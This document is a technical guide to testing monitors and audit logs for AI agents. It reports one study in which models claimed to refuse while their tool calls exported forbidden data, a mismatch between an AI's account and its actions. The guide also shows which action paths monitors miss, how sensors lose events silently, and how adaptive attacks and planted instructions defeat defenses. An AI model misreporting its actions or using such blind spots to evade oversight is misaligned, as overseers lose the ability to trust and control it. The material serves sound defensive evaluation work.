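People often forget how rare a condition is when they interpret a test for it, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to software that searches a computer system's records for break-ins. He expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which opens with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

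Axelsson then imagined a small computer site that produces a million log records a day. He grouped the records into 100,000 events and assumed that two were break-ins. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the site would have about one false alarm a day. Precision would be about 67% if the detector caught every break-in and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the site would have 100 false alarms a day and precision would be at most 2%. Several detectors whose published results he compared had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times his target.

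Axelsson admits that his frequencies are subjective and asks for measurements to replace them. The figure of 10 harmful actions in the example above is just as uncertain, and precision depends heavily on it. If an attack made 1,000 of the 100,000 actions harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 44%. A product's stated precision is therefore meaningful only if the vendor also states how common harmful actions were in the test.

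### Alarms per call and per session

If a monitor flags each acceptable call with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n acceptable calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor flags 1.2% of calls, a session of 50 calls has a 45% chance of at least one alarm, and a session of 200 calls has a 91% chance. A vendor could truthfully describe the same monitor as flagging 1.2% of calls or 45% of 50-call sessions.

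Snowflake's system flagged fewer than 0.2% of its series of steps, compared with Aegis's 1.2%, but the roughly sixfold difference depends on the unit used. If each series contained 50 calls and the errors were independent, 0.2% per series would equal about 0.004% per call. The per-call rate also depends on what counts as one call. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic's auto-mode classifier treats several shell commands joined by `&&` as one action, so a test that counted each command separately would give a different rate.

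Errors are often not independent, because a monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. All six of Aegis's false positives were database queries with an OR condition, so an agent that runs such a query every night may raise the same false alarm every night. Suppose that only a tenth of sessions contain the kind of call that the monitor misclassifies, and that it wrongly flags 12% of calls in those sessions and none in the others. The average is still 1.2% per call, but only about 10% of 50-call sessions have a false alarm, with an average of six in each affected session.

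Repeated mistakes are easier to fix than scattered ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the database tool from the rule, which would remove Aegis's six false positives and keep the rule on for other tools. The exemption would also let through real attacks of that type on the database tool, so the tester should measure recall again after adding it.

### How testers choose the acceptable actions

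A false-positive rate depends on which acceptable actions the tester includes. Aegis's 500 acceptable calls were routine work, sampled from what Yuan and colleagues call "production-like workflows". With six errors, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.6%. Even if the calls of the company in the example above resembled this sample, it could get from 550 to 2,600 false alarms a day.

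A tester can also choose acceptable actions that resemble harmful ones. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a monitor of the same name, uses a set of 300 scenarios designed this way. For example, the monitor should allow `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which deletes a project's downloaded code libraries, but block `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Such pairs test whether a monitor responds to what a command does or only to the text `rm -rf`. The acceptable actions in these tests probably cause more false alarms than ordinary work would.

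### The DKnownAI comparison

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with three products they describe as its competitors, writing from DKnownAI Guard's side. They took their acceptable examples from collections of harmful text. They drew 1,018 entries at random from eight public datasets whose makers had labelled every entry malicious or harmful. The entries included attempts to override an agent's instructions and requests for hateful or violent content.

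People then reviewed each entry and decided that a guardrail should block 852 and allow 166. Li and colleagues sent all the entries to the four products and classified each answer as "blocked" or "allowed". The true-negative rate is the share of acceptable entries that a product allowed, or one minus its false-positive rate.

| Product | Harmful entries blocked | Recall | Acceptable entries allowed | True-negative rate |
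|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 of 852 | 96.5% | 150 of 166 | 90.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 812 of 852 | 95.3% | 145 of 166 | 87.3% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 of 852 | 87.2% | 149 of 166 | 89.8% |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 of 852 | 83.9% | 142 of 166 | 85.5% |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures, but it had only one more true negative than AWS. Its false-positive rate of 9.6% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. The labels add further uncertainty because Li and colleagues call the examples highly ambiguous but do not report how many people reviewed each entry or how often the reviewers agreed.

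The paper attributes the low true-negative rates to the difficulty of these examples, not to a fault in the products, but its conclusion calls Azure's result a sign of a "common deficiency" in guardrails. The first explanation fits the data better because every acceptable entry came from a dataset of supposedly harmful text.

The proportion of harmful entries also makes the products look more precise than they would be in use. In the test, 98% of DKnownAI Guard's alarms were correct because 84% of the entries were harmful. If it kept the same error rates on 100,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, it would raise about 9,600 false alarms and its precision would be 0.1%. It would probably do much better on ordinary actions, but the test can't show how much.

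### Why neither test predicts a customer's alarm rate

A customer's false-positive rate is the average of the rates for each kind of acceptable action, weighted by how often its agents perform that kind. If a share w_k of acceptable actions belongs to kind k, and the monitor flags a share f_k of them, then

f = sum over all kinds of w_k × f_k.

A customer's mix of actions will differ from the one in the Aegis test. If a reporting agent used OR conditions in 20% of its calls and Aegis flagged all of them, the false-positive rate would be at least 20%. The DKnownAI comparison estimates the false-positive rate only for borderline text. If 2% of a customer's traffic were that ambiguous and DKnownAI Guard never flagged the rest, its overall rate would be about 0.2%. The product with the lower published rate could therefore raise more false alarms for a particular customer.

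### A false-positive rate of 98.4%

*AgentTrust* reports that NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding safety checks to language-model applications, wrongly flagged 98.4% of safe actions, or 185 of 188. The test's 630 scenarios also included 98 that deserved a warning and 344 that deserved a block.

The test used NeMo's "self check input" feature, which asks a language model whether to block a user's message. It replaced the message with an agent's action and supplied a custom prompt. The model was DeepSeek-V3, which the test also used as a plain judge with a different prompt and without NeMo:

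| System | Safe actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a plain judge | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 text patterns | 0% | 85.2% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |

A warning on a safe action counts as a false positive, and a warning on a dangerous action counts as a miss.

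The same model flagged only 3.2% of safe actions when used as a plain judge, so the model alone can't explain the 98.4%. The prompt is a more likely cause. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes the feature as a check on user input and calls its sample prompts only a starting point. One sample instructs the model to block any message that "contains code or asks you to execute code". Under that instruction, even `git status`, which only lists changed files, should fail the check. The software also treats "yes" as "block", which could cause errors when the model is asked whether an action is safe. Reversed answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would have let the dangerous actions through.

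*AgentTrust* says the result "is not a tuning artifact" and attributes it to a design meant for chatbots. Testing one custom prompt can't establish that. The 98.4% figure is good evidence that this configuration was useless for checking commands, but we can infer little from it about NeMo Guardrails with a prompt written and tested for that purpose. The test code is public, so a reviewer could rerun the comparison with only the prompt changed.

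AgentTrust's own results may be too favorable because its developers added a rule when a scenario exposed a missing one, then kept that scenario in the test. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the scenarios were new to the monitor.

### Choosing a threshold

Many monitors give each action a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. The sensitivity setting in Datadog's AI Guard is one such threshold, with a default of 0.5. Broadening the pattern in a written rule has a similar effect to lowering a threshold, since it catches more variants of an attack but also more harmless commands.

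A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A single pair of error rates is one point on the curve, so two products tested at different points are hard to compare. In the DKnownAI comparison, Li and colleagues counted any Azure severity score above zero as a block but counted only high-confidence detections from Lakera. Different thresholds could have changed the ranking.

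The best threshold also depends on how many alarms people can read. The error rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that reviewers read 100 alarms a day, chosen at random if there are more.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms a day | Precision | Harmful actions reviewers find, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 1.2% | 1,209 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.2% | 208 | 4% | 4.1 |
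| 0.8 | 60% | 0.02% | 26 | 23% | 6 |

The setting with the lowest recall finds the most harm because the reviewers can read all of its alarms. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first would narrow the gap, if the scores are informative.

### Alarms that nobody reads

Reviewing 1,209 alarms at three minutes each would take about 60 hours, or a working day for more than seven people. If the company doesn't hire those reviewers, most alarms will go unread.

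People may also stop trusting the alarms they do read. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cites research on operators of power stations and factories, and concludes that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. He also repeats old advice about burglar alarms, that an intruder should strike during normal operation, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker who can make an agent set off false alarms could exploit this too.

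*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so it proposes policies that wait before responding. An agent monitor could, for example, alert a person only after two alarms in the same session. If each call had an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, this rule would reduce the share of 50-call sessions with a false alert from 45% to 12%. It would help much less if the monitor repeated the same mistake, and it would miss an attack that needed only one action.

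### Measuring the rate on a customer's own traffic

A customer can learn a monitor's false-positive rate most directly by running it on the customer's own agents without blocking anything. Datadog's *Set Up AI Guard* says the default policy only monitors. Bordeau, Mola and George, in *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*, suggest reviewing false positives in this mode before turning on blocking.

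Suppose a two-week trial records 1.4 million actions and 16,800 alarms. Reviewers read a random 400 of the alarms and find that 4 are genuine. Precision is therefore about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.5%. About 16,600 alarms are false, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

A trial can measure the false-positive rate well without finding the harmful actions that the monitor missed, because even 1,000 of them would change the number of acceptable actions by less than 0.1%. The same trial may provide almost no information about recall.

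The trial should cover all the customer's agents and any unusual jobs, such as month-end reports. If staff adjust the rules during the trial, they need to measure the result on later traffic. Axelsson suspected that a large American evaluation of intrusion detectors had understated false alarms because it varied the attacks between development and testing but not the ordinary traffic.

Monitor-only mode also can't show what an agent does after a block. The agent may give up or try several similar commands, which can set off more false alarms. The mode doesn't stop harmful actions, so the customer has to keep its other protections in place during the trial.

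### When false alarms are cheap

Low precision matters less if the monitor blocks an action automatically and the agent can easily do something else. Let p be precision, H the average cost of a harmful action that the monitor would prevent, and C the average cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable one. Blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

At the example's precision of 0.8%, H must be more than about 126 times C to justify blocking. If a wrong block wastes one minute of an agent's time, blocking is justified when the harm it prevents would take just over two hours to repair. The same 1,200 false alarms would be a far greater burden if a person had to investigate each one.

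Claude Code's auto mode works partly in this way. According to Anthropic, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. At a false alarm rate of 1.2% per call, the chance of three independent false alarms in a row is about two in a million. But an agent that retries a command the classifier consistently blocks by mistake could reach the limit in three calls.

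The harm from a wrong block also depends on the action. Delaying the deletion of a temporary file does little harm. Delaying a command that would restore a failed payment system could do more harm than many of the actions the monitor prevents. *AgentTrust* recommends its more sensitive configuration, which adds a language model to the rules, for production data and irreversible operations. It recommends the rules alone for interactive programming, where each refusal interrupts the user. A company can also set a different threshold for each kind of action a single agent takes.

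## How to design the test, with a worked example

A test of a monitor should start from a written claim that could turn out to be false. "Full visibility into agent activity" is too vague, because a vendor could reconcile it with almost any result. "Records every process the agent starts" is much better, because a single process that is in the reference record but missing from the monitor's log refutes it, although no number of matches can prove it.

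Even the better claim leaves room for argument afterwards. The vendor might say that a process started by cron doesn't count, or that the missing entry would have arrived an hour later. The reviewer and the vendor should therefore agree on a fuller version before the test, such as:

> On the listed versions of Linux, the monitor records within 60 seconds the program, arguments and parent of every process descended from the harness, or reports that it has lost records.

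This claim covers only recording. A claim about judgment needs its own wording and threshold, for example that the monitor flags at least 75% of forbidden actions.

### Four combinations of wording and effect

Many test sets contain ordinary work and obvious attacks. The harmful actions in these sets also sound harmful, so a monitor that reacts to words can score as well as one that observes what happens. To tell the two monitors apart, a tester has to vary the wording and the effect of actions independently.

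Suppose a company lets its agents upload sales reports to its own archive and nowhere else. The tester prepares a script that uploads a report, and changes only the destination and the wording. The harmless version has the name `refresh.py` and follows a request to update the figures. The alarming version has the name `steal_data.py` and follows a request to steal them. That gives four cells:

| Wording | Effect | Correct verdict | Monitor that reads only text | Monitor that observes execution |
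|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Upload to the archive | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Harmless | Upload to an unapproved server | Flag | Allow | Flag |
| Alarming | Upload to the archive | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| Alarming | Upload to an unapproved server | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The monitors differ only in the two middle rows, which the usual test sets leave out.

Real monitors fall somewhere between these extremes, and two averages show where. Let q be the share of actions flagged in a cell, with H or A for harmless or alarming wording and P or F for a permitted or forbidden effect. Then

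influence of wording = ½ [(q_AP − q_HP) + (q_AF − q_HF)],

influence of effect = ½ [(q_HF − q_HP) + (q_AF − q_AP)].

The text-only monitor in the table scores 1 for wording and 0 for effect, and the execution monitor scores the reverse.

Models sometimes use harmless wording while taking a forbidden action. In an example from *Mind the GAP* (2026), a model replied "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" while it called tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings. A filter on replies would record a refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found the same mismatch. In the worst case, it affected 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

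Wording also includes the form in which an agent writes an action. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote recorded tool calls as Python code and as shell commands, and a program confirmed that every version named the same tool and arguments. On tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set with planted instructions, the shell version raised the false-positive rates of four of the five specialized classifiers by 21 to 47 percentage points. TS-Guard's rate, for example, rose from 7.8% to 29%. The rates of the fifth classifier and the leading general-purpose models hardly changed.

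Every test of this kind needs a control like the one Demirkiran and Ernstberger used. They added blank spaces to the end of actions, which changed 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on the AgentDojo tasks, and counted only the changes beyond that level. They also removed the agent's explanation of each action, which made one classifier flag acceptable actions more often and another flag them less often. A tester should therefore hold the explanation constant.

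The four-cell design is fair only if the policy depends on the effect alone. Often it doesn't, so changing the text can change the right answer. In Microsoft's example, the blind-copied email to an attacker would have been acceptable if the user had asked for that recipient. In a second study, *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded a tag that marks text from outside sources. They acknowledge that the new tag made the untrusted origin more explicit and that nobody independently checked whether the edited cases still deserved the same verdict. People who don't know the monitor's answers should make that check before a test begins.

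A company whose policies depend on the user's wishes should add a companion test that reverses the design. The agent always sends the same email to the same address, half the time because the user requested it and half the time because of a planted instruction. A monitor that records only processes and connections can't tell these cases apart, so this test exposes its weakness, just as the four cells expose a text filter's.

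### One effect by several paths

Next, the tester keeps the report, the destination and the wording the same and changes only the action path. The agent might upload the report through a tool server, then with a shell command, then from a background process. Any difference in the results should come from the path.

ActPlane's evaluation used this approach on a small scale, testing each of 38 rules with a direct, a scripted and a hidden violation. Zheng and colleagues also had one agent generate the runs without access to the rule language or the monitors, and another write the rules without access to the runs.

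Each path needs permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, because a monitor that flagged every scheduled job would get a perfect score on the scheduled-job path if all the jobs tested were forbidden. For each rule, Zheng and colleagues included permitted runs that came close to the rule's limit and others that resembled a violation.

The list of paths should include those the company's own agents take, plus any they could take but normally don't. As with planted actions, the tester has to confirm from the reference record that each attempt took effect.

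### Faults in the sensor

A monitor that works on the day of the test may later stop recording without anyone noticing. The tester can cause four common faults on purpose and check what the product reports:

| Fault | How to cause it | What the product should report |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped collector | Stop the program that gathers the sensor's events, then perform a known action | Which machine stopped recording and when, and the length of the gap |
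| Full queue | Start numbered, harmless processes faster than the monitor can store the events | How many events it lost, of what kind and when |
| Software upgrade | Upgrade the kernel, the harness and the monitor one at a time, then repeat known actions | Whether it still records each kind of action, not just whether it is installed |
| New sub-agent | Have the agent start a helper that performs a known action | The helper's identity, the agent that started it, and whether the monitor covers it |

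In all four cases, the worst response is a dashboard that looks normal.

A stopped collector can't report its own failure, so another component has to detect that it has stopped sending data. The tester should measure how long that takes. After a restart, the product should still show the gap, because an investigator who finds no alarms for Tuesday afternoon needs to know that nothing was recording then.

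A kernel sensor copies events into a fixed amount of memory, which fills up if another program doesn't empty it fast enough. Falco publishes counters for the events it loses, with separate totals for new processes, connections and opened files, though these categories don't cover everything. Based on figures from its users, Falco suggests accepting a loss of 1% to 2% on a small group of busy servers. Its sample log comes from a machine with about 93,000 events a second, so a 1% loss would be about 930 events a second. That may be tolerable for general monitoring, but it refutes a claim that the monitor records every process.

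A setting determines what happens when the queue is full. Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*, from an older version of its documentation, lists four choices: ignore the loss, log it, raise an alert, or exit. According to *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)*, Linux's built-in audit system has a default queue of 64 events, which bursts of activity can overrun. When the queue is full, the kernel can discard the record silently, send a message to the system log, or halt the machine (Grubb, 2015, *audit_set_failure(3)*). Logging is the default. Halting ensures that the machine does no further work without a record, but few companies would accept it on a server that customers depend on.

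Numbering the processes makes losses easy to check. If the tester starts 10,000 processes and the monitor records 9,700, the monitor should report 300 losses. If it reports zero, the log is incomplete with no indication that anything is missing.

Upgrades can leave a sensor installed but useless. According to Duke University's *CrowdStrike "Reduced Functionality Mode" (RFM)*, CrowdStrike's Linux sensor enters this mode when neither of its two ways of running is supported on the machine. It then processes no events and registers no detections, but it keeps sending "heartbeat" messages, so a heartbeat shows that the sensor is installed, not that it is monitoring anything.

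Broadcom's *Linux agent error* describes a clearer status message. After an incompatible kernel upgrade, Carbon Black App Control reports, "Agent is not protecting the computer because kernel is not connected." Broadcom's *Carbon Black Cloud Linux Sensor reporting 'Error (Contact support)' on RHEL 9.8* describes a less explicit status in a related product. After an upgrade, the sensor's eBPF program failed to load, and either the console displayed the error in the title or the sensor went into bypass mode. Administrators would know that something was wrong but not necessarily that recording had stopped.

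Toyoda and colleagues expect a harness monitor to check a sub-agent only if the sub-agent shares the main agent's dispatcher (the part of the harness that carries out tool calls) or inherits its monitoring settings, but they did not test this. A tester should run one sub-agent on the same machine as the main agent and another on a different machine. If the product has no sensor on the second machine, it can still report that the agent delegated work to a machine it doesn't monitor.

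### Isolation and harmless stand-ins

The agent's actions need to have real effects without doing real damage. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, runs every task in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset. The agent works in web applications that the testers built and run on their own servers, so nothing it does reaches the outside world. Each hazardous task is also paired with a similar harmless one.

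A security test can likewise use invented customer records, a server on the test network as the unapproved destination, and a folder created only for the agent to delete. Resetting the machine between runs prevents leftover files or background processes from affecting the next result.

Isolation can also spoil a test. If the test network blocks every outgoing connection, the forbidden upload fails before the monitor has anything to detect. The network must let the upload reach the stand-in server and no further. The stand-ins should also look ordinary, since a monitor could pass the test just by recognizing a server name like `forbidden-test`.

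Before counting misses, the tester should confirm that the product is connected properly. AgentStatus, which sells monitoring for agents, sent the same scenarios to seven products for its report *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026). LangSmith stored 188 runs with no inputs or outputs, and the testers nearly reported that it discarded the inputs and outputs. It needed a different data format, and the content appeared once the agent supplied that format. Langfuse dropped the records without reporting an error until the testers added a required setting.

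These were set-up faults, so counting them as misses would have been unfair to the vendors. But a customer could make the same mistakes and get no warning. A good report would record both facts. For Lakera Guard, AgentStatus first confirmed that the product blocked two obvious attacks, which showed that the connection worked.

### Withheld cases, repeated runs and fixed versions

A vendor needs some examples to configure its product, but results on those examples show little about how it will perform on new ones. After ActPlane missed some violations, Zheng and colleagues gave the rule-writing agent the evidence from each miss and let it revise the rule once. Detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%, but they measured this on the runs that had prompted the revisions. To find out how well the revised rules generalize, they would need to test them on violations the rule-writing agent had never encountered.

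Withholding a random sample may not be enough. In their study of shortcuts, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a deliberately crude classifier that memorized whether each tool's calls were usually safe or unsafe and ignored everything else. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.901 when the training and test data both included cases from all four subject areas. The score fell to 0.495 when they withheld an entire subject area, largely because few tools appeared in more than one area. A tester should therefore withhold whole tasks or tools, and should finalize the list of cases before anyone runs the monitor on them.

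Repeated runs matter when the monitor uses a language model, because the same input can get different verdicts. If a monitor catches an action 70% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of making it look reliable, but the chance that it catches the action in all of five independent runs is only 17%. Repeats add little for a written rule that always gives the same answer, though they can reveal lost events.

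The order of the runs matters too. In the same study, Demirkiran and Ernstberger presented 64 cases in five versions, three times each, for 960 calls to a hosted model. They mixed the versions together so that a gradual change in the model wouldn't look like an effect of the wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new tag on outside text reduced blocking by 8.3 percentage points, and meaningless tool names raised it by 11.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same edits changed blocking by 0 and 1 point, respectively.

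A test result applies only to the version of the product that was tested. The report should identify the monitor, its rules and threshold, the harness, the model, the kernel and the reference sensor. Toyoda and colleagues identify each software image in guardscope by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, because a vendor can reuse a version number for altered software. A hosted classifier is harder to tie to a version because the provider can change it without notice. The tester can record the test dates and later rerun a small fixed set of test cases to detect a change.

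### An opponent who adapts

A fixed test measures a monitor's average performance on cases the tester chose. Like a customer's false-positive rate, that average depends on the mix of actions, in this case the share of forbidden actions that take each path. An opponent who can learn from failed attempts will, over time, concentrate on the path the monitor handles worst, so recall falls from the average toward the rate on that path. The same applies to kinds of wording or any other feature that a classifier handles unevenly.

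*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each one. More than 90% of the attempts succeeded against most of the defenses, although most of the original tests had reported success rates near zero. Those defenses deal with hostile text, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to a monitor that observes execution. Evidence about such monitors is scarce. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces written policies. That test used a single attack template, and the monitor withstood it.

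A company that expects determined attackers should commission a separate adaptive test in the isolated environment. The report should present the result separately from the fixed-test figures. It should also state how much time, how much information and how many attempts the testers had, because their failure to get past the monitor in one afternoon is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

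### A worked example

Suppose a vendor claims that its monitor examines every forbidden action, and a company tests the claim before buying. The numbers here are invented. The forbidden effect is uploading fake customer records to an unapproved server. The agent attempts it 50 times on each of six paths, half with harmless wording and half with alarming wording. It also performs 500 permitted uploads on each path, split the same way. A separate kernel sensor confirms that all 3,300 actions took effect.

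The company sets its requirements before the test. On every path its agents can use, the monitor must examine at least 75% of forbidden actions. It must flag at least 75% of all forbidden actions and no more than 3% of permitted ones. The monitor passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for each rate meets the requirement.

| Path | Seen, of 50 | Flagged, of 50 | Coverage | False alarms, of 500 |
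|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tool server | 50 | 44 | 100% | 9 |
| Local tool server | 50 | 43 | 100% | 8 |
| Shell command | 45 | 39 | 90% | 8 |
| Script written earlier | 20 | 16 | 40% | 4 |
| Background process | 10 | 8 | 20% | 1 |
| Scheduled job | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 175 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 58% | 30 of 3,000 |

The main results follow from the totals:

- Recall on seen actions is 150 / 175, or 86%.
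- Overall recall is 150 / 300, or 50%.
- The false-positive rate is 30 / 3,000, or 1%.

Of the 150 missed actions, 125 never reached the monitor and 25 reached it but were not flagged. A perfect classifier receiving the same actions would raise overall recall only to 58%. Precision in the test was 83%, but it would probably be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than one action in 11 is forbidden.

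The monitor saw none of the 50 scheduled jobs, but that doesn't prove it would never see one. The 95% upper confidence bound on its coverage of scheduled jobs is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 6%. This bound assumes that the 50 attempts are independent, which is doubtful because they are near-copies of one job. If the vendor confirms that the product has no hook for scheduled jobs, the coverage is zero.

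The four cells show how far the verdicts depended on wording:

| | Permitted effect | Forbidden effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording | 6 of 1,500 flagged (0.4%) | 66 of 150 flagged (44%) |
| Alarming wording | 24 of 1,500 flagged (1.6%) | 84 of 150 flagged (56%) |

The earlier formulas give an influence of 49 percentage points for effect and 6.6 for wording, so the monitor responds mainly to the effect and less to the wording. Alarming wording also quadrupled the false-positive rate. If only 2% of the company's permitted actions sounded alarming, instead of half, the overall rate would be about 0.4% rather than 1%.

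The monitor missed the five shell commands for the same reason. According to the reference record, they all ran during a burst of activity that filled the monitor's queue, but the monitor reported no lost events. In the other fault tests, it reported a stopped collector after 40 seconds and an incompatible kernel immediately, and it correctly reported a new sub-agent.

Now suppose that the company's agents can use only the first three paths:

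| | Requirement | All six paths | First three paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage on any path | At least 75% | 0% (at most 6%) | 90% (79% to 96%) |
| Recall on seen actions | None | 86% | 87% |
| Overall recall | At least 75% | 50% (44% to 56%) | 84% (77% to 89%) |
| False-positive rate | At most 3% | 1.0% (0.7% to 1.4%) | 1.7% (1.1% to 2.4%) |
| Verdict | | Fail | Pass |

The product and its classifier are the same in both columns. Excluding the three paths with poor coverage raises recall. It also raises the false-positive rate, because a monitor can't raise a false alarm about an action it never observes. The five missed shell commands disprove the vendor's claim in either column, even though the product meets the company's requirements on three paths.

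The favorable verdict depends on the agents being unable to use the other paths. The company should remove the permissions those paths need, then repeat the 50 attempts on each path. If the reference sensor records no effect, the report can list those actions as prevented. A month of logs without a scheduled job would not be enough evidence, because a planted instruction could make an agent do something new.

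A reviewer could report the result like this:

> The monitor passes conditionally for agents restricted to tool servers and approved shell commands, and fails for agents that can also run their own scripts, background processes or scheduled jobs. The vendor claims that version 4.2 examines every forbidden action, but it examined 175 of 300 and flagged 150. It examined none of the 50 scheduled jobs, so its coverage of that path is at most about 6%. On the approved paths, it flagged 126 of 150 forbidden actions (84%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 89%) and 25 of 1,500 permitted actions (1.7%). Half of the permitted actions used alarming wording, so the false alarm rate in ordinary work may be lower. As conditions of the pass, the company must block the other three paths, confirm the block by test, and repeat the monitor test after any upgrade to the monitor, harness or kernel. The vendor must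 also make the monitor report lost events, because it lost five when its queue filled and reported none. The test used one forbidden effect and a fixed set of attempts, so it does not estimate recall for other kinds of harm or against an opponent who adapts. The appendix lists the software versions, settings and individual results.

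## What an audit log can prove about an agent's actions

When its queue filled in the worked example, the monitor lost five events and did not report the loss. Every entry it kept could still be accurate, detailed and unaltered, but an investigator reading the log later could not tell from those entries that five others were missing.

An audit log is a record that an organization keeps so that someone can later establish what happened. Its value as evidence depends on four properties, and a log can be strong on one and weak on another. In the report task, an agent ran `refresh.py`, which was supposed to update `report.csv` and also opened an outside connection. A log of that task could fail in four ways:

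| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every relevant action has an entry | The connection has no entry |
| Detail | Each entry contains what an investigator needs | An entry shows that the agent used the shell but omits the command |
| Integrity | Each entry is still as the recorder wrote it | Someone later changes `refresh.py` to `report.py` |
| Truth | Each entry was correct when the recorder wrote it | An entry says "Report updated", but the script failed to write the file |

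How far a log entry can be trusted depends partly on where each field came from. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a gateway that keeps its own observations separate from information the agent supplies. The gateway can establish the user's authenticated identity, the tool's address and the time of the call. A label such as "refresh the sales report" is only the agent's description of its work. If the agent's information conflicts with the gateway's, the gateway's value takes priority, and the log can record the conflict for an investigator.

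### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function computes a short fingerprint from any piece of data. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers an entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is an entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

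| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User asks for the September figures | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Agent runs `python3 refresh.py` | 7c09 | 93d0 |
| 3. Agent replies that the report is ready | e2b6 | 15fa |

Suppose someone changes the command in entry 2 to `python3 report.py`. The entry's fingerprint is now 93d0, which doesn't match the stored 7c09. If they replace 7c09 with 93d0, entry 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint was computed from 7c09. They can recalculate entry 3's fingerprint too, which makes the chain consistent again, but it then ends in 15fa.

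Anyone who kept a copy of e2b6 can therefore detect the edit. Without an outside copy, a person who controls the log can rewrite the whole chain undetected. They could also delete entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

The chain can't reveal the script's outside connection, because the recorder never received it. All three original fingerprints still match.

### What signatures, numbers, heartbeats and timestamps add

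A digital signature uses two related keys. The recorder signs an entry with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. Someone who alters the entry needs the private key to produce a valid signature for the new text. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine may be able to use a key stored there. A false entry can also have a valid signature.

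Sequence numbers can reveal lost entries if the recorder assigns them before the loss happens. Suppose a sensor numbers five events from 41 to 45 as they occur, and a full queue loses number 43. The log then jumps from 42 to 44, which reveals the loss. If the program that stores the entries assigned the numbers after the queue, the four surviving events would be numbered 41 to 44, with no gap. In either design, an event the sensor has no hook for gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

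Entry numbers alone can't reveal missing entries at the end of a log, because a log that stops at 42 looks complete. A heartbeat, a message that the recorder sends at fixed intervals, can reveal the loss if it includes the latest entry number. If the noon heartbeat gives 45, a log that ends at 42 is missing three entries. Heartbeats also help distinguish an hour without activity from an hour when the recorder wasn't running. But a recorder, like CrowdStrike's sensor in its reduced mode, may keep sending heartbeats while it processes no events.

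An ordinary timestamp comes from the machine's own clock, which an attacker or administrator may be able to change. To get an outside timestamp, the recorder sends its latest fingerprint to a separate service, which adds the time and signs both. If the service stamps e2b6 at 10:00, the three entries existed in that form by 10:00. The stamp doesn't show when the agent ran the command, or that nobody changed the entries before 10:00. More frequent stamps leave less time for an undetected change.

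*Auditable Agents* ranks the integrity of a log on four levels:

- **Level 0:** The log has no protection, so someone can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1:** The log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link connects them.
- **Level 2:** A hash chain connects the entries.
- **Level 3:** Signatures let a third party check the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

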